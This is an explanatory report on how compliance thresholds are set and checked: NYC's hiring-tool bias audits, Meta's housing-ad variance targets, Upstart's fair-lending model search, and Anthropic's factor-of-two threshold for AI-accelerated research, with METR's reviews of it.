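The best early evidence comes from *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed pages of 391 employers. The researchers checked everything the students found, then found two more audits by writing to the employers.

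| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Most of the sample came from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about jobs in, for example, warehouses or restaurants. The researchers also added employers they already knew had published audits to the list they sampled from, so 5 percent may be too high for employers in general. However, the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

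Later counts were also low. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) cited a public tracker that listed 25 companies with audits, two of which had since taken them down. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500.

### Why nobody can interpret a missing audit

Wright and colleagues reject the conclusion that 95 percent of the employers broke the law. If the students found no audit on an employer's website, the employer may not use a hiring tool at all. It may use one but give more weight to interviews, so the law doesn't cover the tool. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have decided to keep its audit private, or have posted it somewhere the students didn't look.

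Some of these employers are violating the law and others aren't, but outsiders can't tell which. The researchers call this "null compliance". They found published audits for 18 of the 391 employers, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. If only those 18 used covered tools, all of them complied, but if 180 did, 90 percent didn't comply.

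Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said it didn't. Those answers may be true, but checking them requires knowing how much weight each employer's recruiters give to the software's score. Two employers could buy identical software and have different duties because they use the score differently. One employer published an audit along with a long disclaimer arguing that the law didn't apply to its tool.

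Another employer said it complied with the law by not using such tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere. Its New York applicants avoid any bias in the tools but may face human recruiters whose bias nobody has measured.

A missing transparency report under California's compute law is just as ambiguous, but the developer's records at least contain a compute figure, while an employer may have no record of how much weight its recruiters give a score.

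Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any software that turns data about job seekers into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that employers should have to register an audit with the city before they use a covered tool. With both changes, an inspector could establish a violation by finding an unregistered tool in use.

### The State Comptroller's audit

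Even when an employer has published an audit, officials can disagree about whether it complies. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same set and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits, so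 stricter enforcement would be good for its business.)

The Comptroller found 17 potential violations, none of them proven. The department's single finding is also hard to trust, because its staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department declined to fully investigate all of the Comptroller's findings, so the true number of violations may never be known.

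Neither review could show how many employers had illegally failed to publish an audit, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find other violations, and it told Columbia News Service in 2024 that it had received none. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

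The department responded that there was no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better complaint handling and closer reviews of bias audits. It refused to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

Enforcement may have become stricter in 2026. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took over the department early in the year, and the city has given it more money, more staff and a new data analysis division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive investigations and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Algorithmic decision-making is one of the early priorities it lists, along with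 pricing, subscriptions and worker protections.

A related law, New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026), requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. It doesn't amend Local Law 144.

### Ratios in the published audits

The first published audits looked very good. Wright and colleagues collected 386 impact ratios from 13 reports, and only nine were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later analysed 116 audits and found that 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8. The results differ partly because the first study counted ratios and the second counted audits, so an audit with one low ratio and 22 high ones is included in the 53 percent. All the low ratios in the larger study involved race, or race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women.

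Both sets of audits probably leave out some of the worst results. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that removed an audit showing low ratios for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

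An employer with a low ratio has good reason not to publish it. Wright and colleagues calculate that ignoring the law costs at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.7 could help the people suing. They consider the pattern of high ratios consistent with selective publication but not proof of it.

The published figures have other weaknesses. In 83 percent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues analysed, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. To see how much this could matter, they calculated a lower and an upper bound for each group's selection rate:

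s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

Here a is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, s is the number of them the tool selected, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Both bounds assume that all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower bound also assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper bound assumes that it selected them all.

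In the city's worked example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, and their impact ratio was 0.84. Another 250 applicants were of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 170/640 (27 percent), if none of the 250 were selected, to 420/640 (66 percent), if all were. If the rate for white applicants, the group with the highest selection rate, stays the same, the ratio could be as low as 0.51 or as high as 1.27.

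In the audits with enough information, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. Gerchick and colleagues think it unlikely that all the missing applicants belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent.

Auditors also have wide freedom to choose data. Cen and Alur note that auditors may leave out certain time periods if the summary discloses it. Employers may share an audit based on pooled data from many companies, so an employer's published ratio may mostly reflect how other companies use the tool. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data, for which the department has set no standards. Some auditors made up for missing data with randomly generated scores, which don't show how the tool treats people.

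One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find a published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

### What the ratio leaves out

Even an accurate ratio from complete data can't show that a tool is fair. The required ratios cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could reject every applicant who is over 55 or uses a wheelchair and have a ratio of 1.00 for each group in the audit. In 2023, the EEOC settled a case against iTutorGroup over software that automatically rejected older applicants.

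The ratio also counts only people who applied. If 1,000 men and 10 women apply and the tool selects half of each group, the ratio is 1.00, and the employer has 500 male candidates and 5 female ones. The audit doesn't show whether few women applied because they never saw the job advertisement, saw it and lost interest, or were rare in the profession.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1.00 in a large sample but would be useless. A good test of a skill that the job requires might have a ratio of 0.75 because applicants from different groups had different training. For this reason, one comment in the department's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit treats any difference between groups as bias. An employer can also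 make the reverse mistake by citing a ratio of 0.95 without having checked whether the score predicts anything.

Applicants who learn that a tool has a ratio of 0.75 might want a person to review their application instead. But the law doesn't require a ratio for human reviewers, and theirs might be lower.

### The case for a crude metric

A more thorough audit would examine the tool's design, its effect on disabled and older applicants, and whether its scores predict job performance. It would reveal much more about one tool, but it would be expensive, and two auditors might use methods too different for anyone to compare their conclusions.

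The impact ratio requires only a count of applicants and selections in each group. The auditor doesn't need the tool's code, which vendors are often reluctant to share. Readers can check the division themselves, and a journalist could rank a hundred employers or follow one for ten years. Wright and colleagues think the law's most useful effect may be to make employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them.

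So far, the published ratios are hard to compare. The city's definition caps ratios at 1.00, but 54 percent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied had at least one ratio above that, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Some employers also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues propose a public archive run by the city, a standard file format and additional ratios that reflect the cutoffs employers use, none of which requires a more sophisticated metric.

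The city could also set a minimum ratio, which Wright and colleagues suggest would improve the law even if the figure were arbitrary and blunt. This would turn the audit into a pass-or-fail test, but it would also give employers with low ratios another reason to declare themselves exempt. The city would therefore first need a definition of coverage that an inspector can check. It would also need a minimum sample size, because with 20 men and 20 women, an even-handed tool would fall below a 0.8 minimum almost half the time.

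## Negotiated tests of Meta's housing ads and Upstart's lending model

New York's hiring audits produce ratios, but employers don't have to keep them above any minimum. In two American discrimination cases, the parties had to set the standard themselves. The Justice Department and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed on numerical targets for housing ads before anyone measured the results. The online lender Upstart and two advocacy groups agreed to have an outside monitor look for fairer versions of Upstart's lending model. But they had no rule for comparing the accuracy of two models, and after more than three years they were at an impasse.

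### The claim against Meta

Facebook advertisers choose who may see an ad, such as adults in Chicago. Meta's software then decides which of those people see it, partly by predicting who will click, so an ad aimed at a whole city can go mostly to one group. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) credit a 2019 study with first separating this effect from advertisers' own choices, by running pairs of ads with identical targeting. Miranda Bogen co-wrote that study and later co-wrote Meta's paper on its remedy.

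In June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act. According to the department's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the complaint alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on legally protected characteristics to decide who received housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing, and the court approved a settlement six days after the department sued. Meta paid $115,054, the largest civil penalty the Act allowed, and stopped letting housing advertisers use a tool that found people similar to their existing customers. It also agreed to build the Variance Reduction System.

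The system works through the auctions in which ads compete for a place on a user's screen. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated chance that the user acts on the ad + ad quality score

Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta's software choose the bids. If a housing ad has been reaching too few women, the system changes the bids to correct the balance. It learns which changes tend to bring the ad's audience closer to the target mix from information about users that doesn't include any individual's sex or race.

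### How the parties measured variance

The eligible audience for an ad is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. An impression is one display of an ad. For each group, Meta calculates two shares. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in those 30 days, and the delivery ratio is its share of this ad's impressions. Then

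variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Variance here means the share of impressions that would have to move from one group to another for the two distributions to match. This differs from the usual statistical meaning. In a hypothetical ad, the eligible ratios are 56 percent white, 13 percent Black, 19 percent Hispanic and 12 percent other, and the delivery ratios are 64, 9, 16 and 11 percent. The differences of 8, 4, 3 and 1 points add up to 16, and the variance is half of that, or 8 percent.

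The parties also had to decide how many ads could have a high variance. They left these targets out of the 2022 settlement and agreed on them in January 2023, after Meta had built the system. In a joint letter, the U.S. government told the court that this agreement extended the settlement's term to 27 June 2026. The court then adopted the targets as an order.

The targets rose in three stages, and the last applied until the end of the term. The table gives the percentage of housing ads that had to fall within each limit, along with the results for May to August 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the outside reviewer's fifth report.

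| Ads and limit on variance | By 30 April 2023 | By 31 August 2023 | From 31 December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At least 300 impressions** | | | | |
| Sex, 10% or less | 80.6 | 84.8 | 90.2 | 93.7 |
| Sex, 5% or less | 68.5 | 73.4 | 78.3 | 86.3 |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 69.7 | 74.0 | 80.1 | 83.8 |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 48.5 | 52.6 | 56.8 | 64.0 |
| **More than 1,000 impressions** | | | | |
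| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6 | 87.2 | 91.7 | 95.1 |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2 | 79.1 | 84.5 | 89.0 |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 72.2 | 76.1 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 54.3 | 57.5 | 61.0 | 68.8 |

Meta met all eight targets in that period. It had also met the first-stage targets comfortably. In Guidehouse's first report, 87.6 percent of ads with at least 300 impressions were within 10 percent on sex, against a target of 80.6, so the early targets were probably not very demanding. The narrowest margins were on estimated race in late 2023, when the final targets first applied. In Guidehouse's third report, 81.3 percent of ads were within the 10 percent limit and 58.8 percent were within the 5 percent limit, 1.2 and 2.0 points above the targets.

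The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports, none covering any period after August 2024. It therefore doesn't show whether Meta kept meeting the targets during the last 22 months of the agreement.

### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse and paid it, and the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. Every four months, Meta gave Guidehouse the totals for each ad, and Guidehouse recalculated the variances. Its results matched Meta's exactly. Both used the same formula on the same data, so the comparison would catch an error in Meta's arithmetic but not a wrong count of who had seen an ad.

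Guidehouse couldn't see data on individual users, so it tested Meta's procedure on 10 million simulated users and 10,000 simulated ads. One test measured the effect of the random noise that Meta adds to its counts by race to protect privacy. When Meta processed the same data 30 times, one ad's variance ranged from 3.12 to 14.07 percent, so the noise could determine whether that ad met the 10 percent limit. Over thousands of ads, the noise mostly cancelled out, and 78.6 percent of ads were within the limit with the noise, compared with 78.1 percent without it.

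The method for estimating race mattered more. Meta doesn't record users' race, so it uses a person's surname and area of residence to calculate the probability of each group, then assigns the person to a group if its probability reaches 50 percent. Guidehouse tried a cutoff of 60 percent on the invented data. The share of ads within the 10 percent limit rose by 1.9 points, and the share within the 5 percent limit fell by 1.9 points. A drop of that size would have used up almost all of Meta's 2.0-point margin in late 2023. Guidehouse accepted the 50 percent cutoff because it was common practice. Meta had also described it in a 2021 white paper, so it didn't choose the cutoff after seeing the results.

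Guidehouse also rechecked the real data, counting every ad with a badly undersized sample or inconsistent totals as a failure. The share of ads within 10 percent on estimated race fell only from 83.8 to 83.0 percent, still above the target of 80.1 percent.

### An independent test of the system

Imana and colleagues tested the system by buying ads and running each one twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which switches the system on, and once without the label. The ads were for things like hair products, golf and universities, because Meta might have rejected a real housing ad that lacked the label. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers chose Black and white people on North Carolina's voter list from different parts of the state and inferred race from where the ad appeared.

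Without the system, the variance by race was above 10 percent in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. The test is partly circular because the researchers estimated the eligible ratio by averaging the results of ads that had the system switched on. But their estimate for Black users, 42 percent, was close to the 43 percent they got by checking how many people on their lists had Meta accounts, so the result probably holds.

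Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which it published no targets. The audience for the hair-product ad was 43 to 44 percent Black when the ad was labelled as housing, 55 to 60 percent when it was labelled as employment or credit, and 60 to 65 percent when it had no label. This is limited evidence, from one ad shown to three audiences, but it suggests that the system did much less where Meta was not bound by an agreed target.

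With the system on, however, an ad reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost the advertiser 12 percent more. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw it less. Imana and colleagues also tried dividing the budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. For the same money, this usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, so the loss of reach wasn't necessary for balance.

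### What the met targets leave out

Variance measures differences in impressions, not in the number of people reached. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible ratios for men and women are equal, the ad's variance by sex is zero.

The targets also count ads equally, whatever their size. Meta could have met them by balancing small ads and leaving the largest ones alone. There is no evidence that it did, but the reviewer's calculations wouldn't have revealed it. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect from about 33,000 political ads, assuming that housing ads have a similar distribution of sizes. The largest 19 percent, roughly the share allowed to exceed the 10 percent limit on race, accounted for 79 percent of the impressions.

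The formula also does not record which group loses out, so Meta could pass even if every shortfall fell on the same group. Under the final targets for ads with at least 300 impressions, 56.8 percent of ads could each give Black users 5 percentage points less than their eligible share, another 23.3 percent could give them 10 points less, and the rest would have no limit.

The test does not cover advertisers' own choices because the eligible audience starts from the advertiser's targeting. For housing ads, the settlement bars targeting options that directly describe or relate to protected characteristics. But advertisers can still reach a skewed audience by uploading lists of people, as Imana and colleagues did for the ads they labelled as housing. If a landlord uploaded a list that was 90 percent white, and white users received 90 percent of that audience's impressions, an ad with the same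 split would have no variance. The complaint also covered religion, disability, family status and national origin, but these had no targets.

Errors in estimating race can hide a real disparity. In another invented case, white and Black users each have an eligible ratio of 50 percent, but 66 percent of an ad's impressions go to white users, so the true variance is 16 percent. Suppose the estimate mislabels a fifth of each group as the other. The measured white share is then 0.66 × 0.8 + 0.34 × 0.2, or 59.6 percent, while the measured eligible ratios are still equal. The measured variance is therefore 9.6 percent, which is within the 10 percent limit.

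### Upstart and the search for a fairer model

Upstart's software predicts whether loan applicants will default or repay early, using unusual data that includes their education. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that this could penalise people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the findings. That December, the company, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the last of the firm's four public reports on Upstart.

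American lending law can treat a model as discriminatory even if nobody intended it to be. The analysis has three steps:

1. Does the model put a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. If so, is there a less discriminatory alternative that would still serve that need?

For the first step, Relman Colfax calculated impact ratios for loan approvals, using a cutoff of 0.90 instead of the usual four-fifths (0.80). The ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants was below 0.90 in both 2021 and 2022. This triggered a search for alternatives, though it didn't prove a violation. The monitor found no sign that any single variable was a close proxy for race. For the second step, it assumed that accurate prediction was a legitimate need.

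Here, a less discriminatory alternative is a model with smaller disparities that predicts about as well. The monitor searched for one by trying different combinations of variables and model settings. The monitor would recommend a candidate only if it also passed ordinary validation checks, didn't create a significant new disparity for another group, and didn't become meaningfully less accurate for one group than for others.

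Relman Colfax's 2022 report, which has the same title, describes a candidate that would probably have qualified. But Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor recommended its method for future versions instead of recommending the candidate.

### The impasse over accuracy

The parties' agreement, published by the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020), called for alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness". The monitor was to propose how close an alternative's predictiveness had to be to the original model's.

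Relman Colfax estimated the likely range of the current model's performance and called it the Uncertainty Interval. An alternative model was acceptable if its estimated performance fell inside that range. Upstart instead directly measured the difference in accuracy between the two models and the uncertainty in that difference.

Upstart argued that the monitor's approach was statistically unsound and would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. Upstart depends on money from lenders and investors, and it said they are highly sensitive to how well it predicts risk. Relman Colfax, the monitor, replied that a difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter in practice. The monitor's 2022 candidate model was almost indistinguishable from Upstart's current model at predicting default alone. But the monitor estimated that the candidate would benefit Upstart directly and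 might harm it indirectly through effects on its lenders and investors.

The monitor's main worry was that, over time, a lender that insists on equal accuracy would rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model, and its testing could become "window-dressing". Developers tune the current model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure, so a fairer alternative will usually score a little lower. Upstart said its approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but Relman Colfax did not verify this.

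### Two models and two verdicts

The two rules can give opposite answers. Suppose a lender tests two models on the same 10,000 past loans. The current model predicts 90.0 percent of outcomes correctly and the alternative predicts 89.6 percent, but the alternative would raise the approval ratio for Black applicants from 0.82 to 0.91.

The 95 percent interval for the current model's accuracy runs from 89.4 to 90.6 percent, and the alternative model's runs from 89.0 to 90.2 percent. The two intervals overlap, and the alternative's score of 89.6 percent is inside the current model's interval. Under the monitor's rule, the lender should adopt the alternative model.

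But the models mostly get the same loans right and wrong. Suppose only the current model is right on 100 loans, and only the alternative is right on 60. Only these 160 loans help show which model is better, and they clearly favour the current one. The difference is −0.40 points, with an interval from −0.65 to −0.15. Under a simple version of Upstart's rule, an alternative fails if this whole interval is below zero, so the lender should reject this one.

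The verdicts also change with the size of the test, even if the models and the rates at which they disagree stay the same.

| Loans in the test | Current model's interval | Interval for the difference, in points | Monitor's rule | Simple version of Upstart's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88.1% to 91.9% | −1.2 to +0.4 | Adopt | Adopt |
| 10,000 | 89.4% to 90.6% | −0.65 to −0.15 | Adopt | Reject |
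| 1,000,000 | 89.94% to 90.06% | −0.42 to −0.38 | Reject | Reject |

This is a problem for both sides, because the alternative makes about 40 more mistakes per 10,000 loans in every row, and whether a lender can accept that doesn't depend on how many loans were in the test. Relman Colfax can partly answer this. Its interval was meant to reflect uncertainty about real-world performance that Upstart's accuracy measure didn't capture, and an interval like that needn't shrink to almost nothing in a large test. On the narrower question of which model is more accurate, Upstart's comparison is better because it takes into account that both models were tested on the same loans.

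A third rule would combine the two positions. The lender would first decide how large a loss would matter, then measure the difference directly, as Upstart did. If the lender could tolerate a loss of 1 point, the alternative would pass in the 10,000-loan test, since the whole interval is above −1. If it could tolerate only 0.1, the alternative would fail. With a limit of 0.5, the result would be undecided and the lender would need more data. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders already set a maximum drop in advance, sometimes the same drop they would accept in an ageing model before rebuilding it. A lender that ignores a loss elsewhere would struggle to argue that an equal loss is intolerable in a fairer model.

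### Agreeing on the rule in advance

Upstart adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations, including the 0.90 cutoff for starting a search. Upstart and the monitor still disagreed about the comparison of accuracy when the monitorship ended in March 2024. Relman Colfax, the monitor, conceded that a court might require an alternative to be as accurate as the current model, or might accept a larger loss of accuracy than the firm had proposed. It asked regulators for guidance.

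Meta and the Justice Department could have had a similar argument. People can reasonably disagree about whether an ad with a variance of 8 percent is discriminatory, and about how to estimate race. But by the time Guidehouse received the first data, the parties had settled the formula, the limits, the share of ads that had to meet them, the sampling of users and the use of privacy noise. Marketing Dive reported that the court could also resolve disputes about compliance. Agreeing in advance meant that Meta couldn't respond to a bad result by proposing a different formula. It didn't make the numbers right, and several of the gaps in the targets come from the agreed formula.

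Upstart's case was harder in one respect, because in 2020 nobody knew how accurate the alternative models would be, so any limit on the loss of accuracy would have been partly a guess. Meta's case suggests a way round this. The parties first agreed on what to build, then set the targets months later, before the first reporting period ended. Upstart and the advocacy groups could have used an old version of the model to learn how much its accuracy normally varied, then fixed the largest acceptable loss, the test data and the treatment of an undecided result before anyone scored an alternative. If they set the limit after seeing that an alternative is 0.4 points less accurate, both sides know that a limit of 0.3 would reject it and a limit of 1 would accept it, so they are no longer arguing only about how much accuracy a lender needs.

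## Anthropic's factor-of-two threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote a threshold for its own research and reworded it twice within five months, whereas Meta and the Justice Department negotiated their targets before the first reporting period ended. The threshold is met when AI systems' help in building their successors doubles the pace of AI progress. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was still below a factor of two. In November, it announced that it had met the threshold, a day after it released a model that it said did not meet it.

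### What has to double

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's safety framework. The version in force since 8 July includes a threshold for automated research and development. Anthropic gives this threshold special weight because every other danger in the policy, such as help with biological weapons, could develop very quickly if AI research sped up.

Anthropic would consider the threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. In the second, AI progress has accelerated dramatically, probably because of automated research. The factor of two belongs to the second case, which has two conditions:

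- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".
- It must be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to bring even more acceleration.

The new rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect if AI weren't contributing much to research and the fastest rate it has observed, over at least three generations of models, without such help.

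Doubling the rate means making two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a company triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain, which a company at double the rate would make in one year. If its compute still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27. That is three years of algorithmic progress at the old rate, so doubling the researchers' output would fall well short.

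### Three wordings in five months

| Version in 2026 | What has to double | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | The AI progress that a model could produce in a year | Progress from 2018 to 2024 |
| 2 April | The rate of progress in overall capabilities, observed or expected | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI |
| 8 July | The same | That rate, and also the fastest extended rate observed without such help |

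One threshold in Anthropic's previous policy was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

Readers then pointed out that the February wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* could refer to doubling researchers' productivity or to doubling progress itself, and the second takes a much bigger speed-up. In April, Anthropic chose the second. It described the change on its website as a clarification that didn't significantly alter the policy's substance, although the policy's changelog acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the definition. The words "observe or expect" also appear in the April version.

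The July change made the threshold stricter. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on an ability index. Ideas have since become harder to find, so the gain would now be 5 points without AI's help, but with that help it is still 10. The company meets the threshold under the April wording, because 10 is double 5, but not under the July wording, because progress is no faster than before.

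Anthropic has a good reason for the change: the threshold should catch the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI, and a steady rate of progress might stay steady. But Anthropic made the change only a week before 15 July, and its August risk report assessed its models as of that date. When the party that has to pass a test can still edit it, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change improves the test or just suits that party. Upstart and its monitor had the same problem with their rule for accuracy.

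### What crossing the threshold requires

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. The company plans to complete ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models systematically for dangerous goals, and get better at finding ways round its own safeguards. It also plans to publish its progress. For the whole industry, it recommends more demanding protections, including security against the strongest plausible attackers, but says it can't commit to them on its own.

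Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with a careless competitor, though it says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances.

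The duty to get external review is the easiest for outsiders to check. If a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information readers need to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must see an almost complete version and publish an opinion. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. If the company crosses the threshold because of what it expects from future models, it is unclear whether any current model triggers the duty.

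### The verdicts of 2026

In its February risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, automating research in any field. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests leading AI models, reviewed this part of the report in May. It agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone, but later evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

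METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that readers had little evidence to assess, because the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic hadn't published.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's next report, the *Risk Report* (2026) for August. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a speed-up above two was plausible.

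Brinsa also reports that METR used figures in the private report to calculate the acceleration implied by one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and got 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the estimates, and readers of the public version couldn't know that Anthropic considered a crossing plausible.

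Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the tests and risks of its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, which are the same model with different safeguards. On 1 September, it rated the risk from automated research as low. One reason it gave was that the model's effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". That doesn't settle whether the trend itself had doubled.

The remaining verdicts came within about a week. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that in early November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 5 November, METR published its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had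 already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days later (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and concluded in the system card that the model did not meet the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

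The last two statements can both be true because the system card is about one finished model, while the filing is about the company's pace, including the effect of models it hasn't finished. Suppose Anthropic's current models speed up progress by a factor of 1.8, and it expects next year's models to speed it up by a factor of 2.3. No current model has doubled the pace, but the company expects a doubling, which is enough under the "observe or expect" clause.

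Someone who read only the system card could still get the wrong impression of where Anthropic stood. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card, complains that readers are "being gaslit" about this risk (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR's pre-release check doesn't settle the question either. It found that Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research, though METR was uncertain (METR, 2026). That finding mainly concerns the first case in Anthropic's policy, in which AI replaces the researchers, and a company could double its pace of research long before that happened.

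### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with their combined time equal to about two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but didn't pay METR.

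METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It called this highly uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. METR estimated that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

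Anthropic had published lower estimates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from a September system card and about 1.7 from another. He says the figure rose to 1.9 because METR included recent models that Anthropic used internally.

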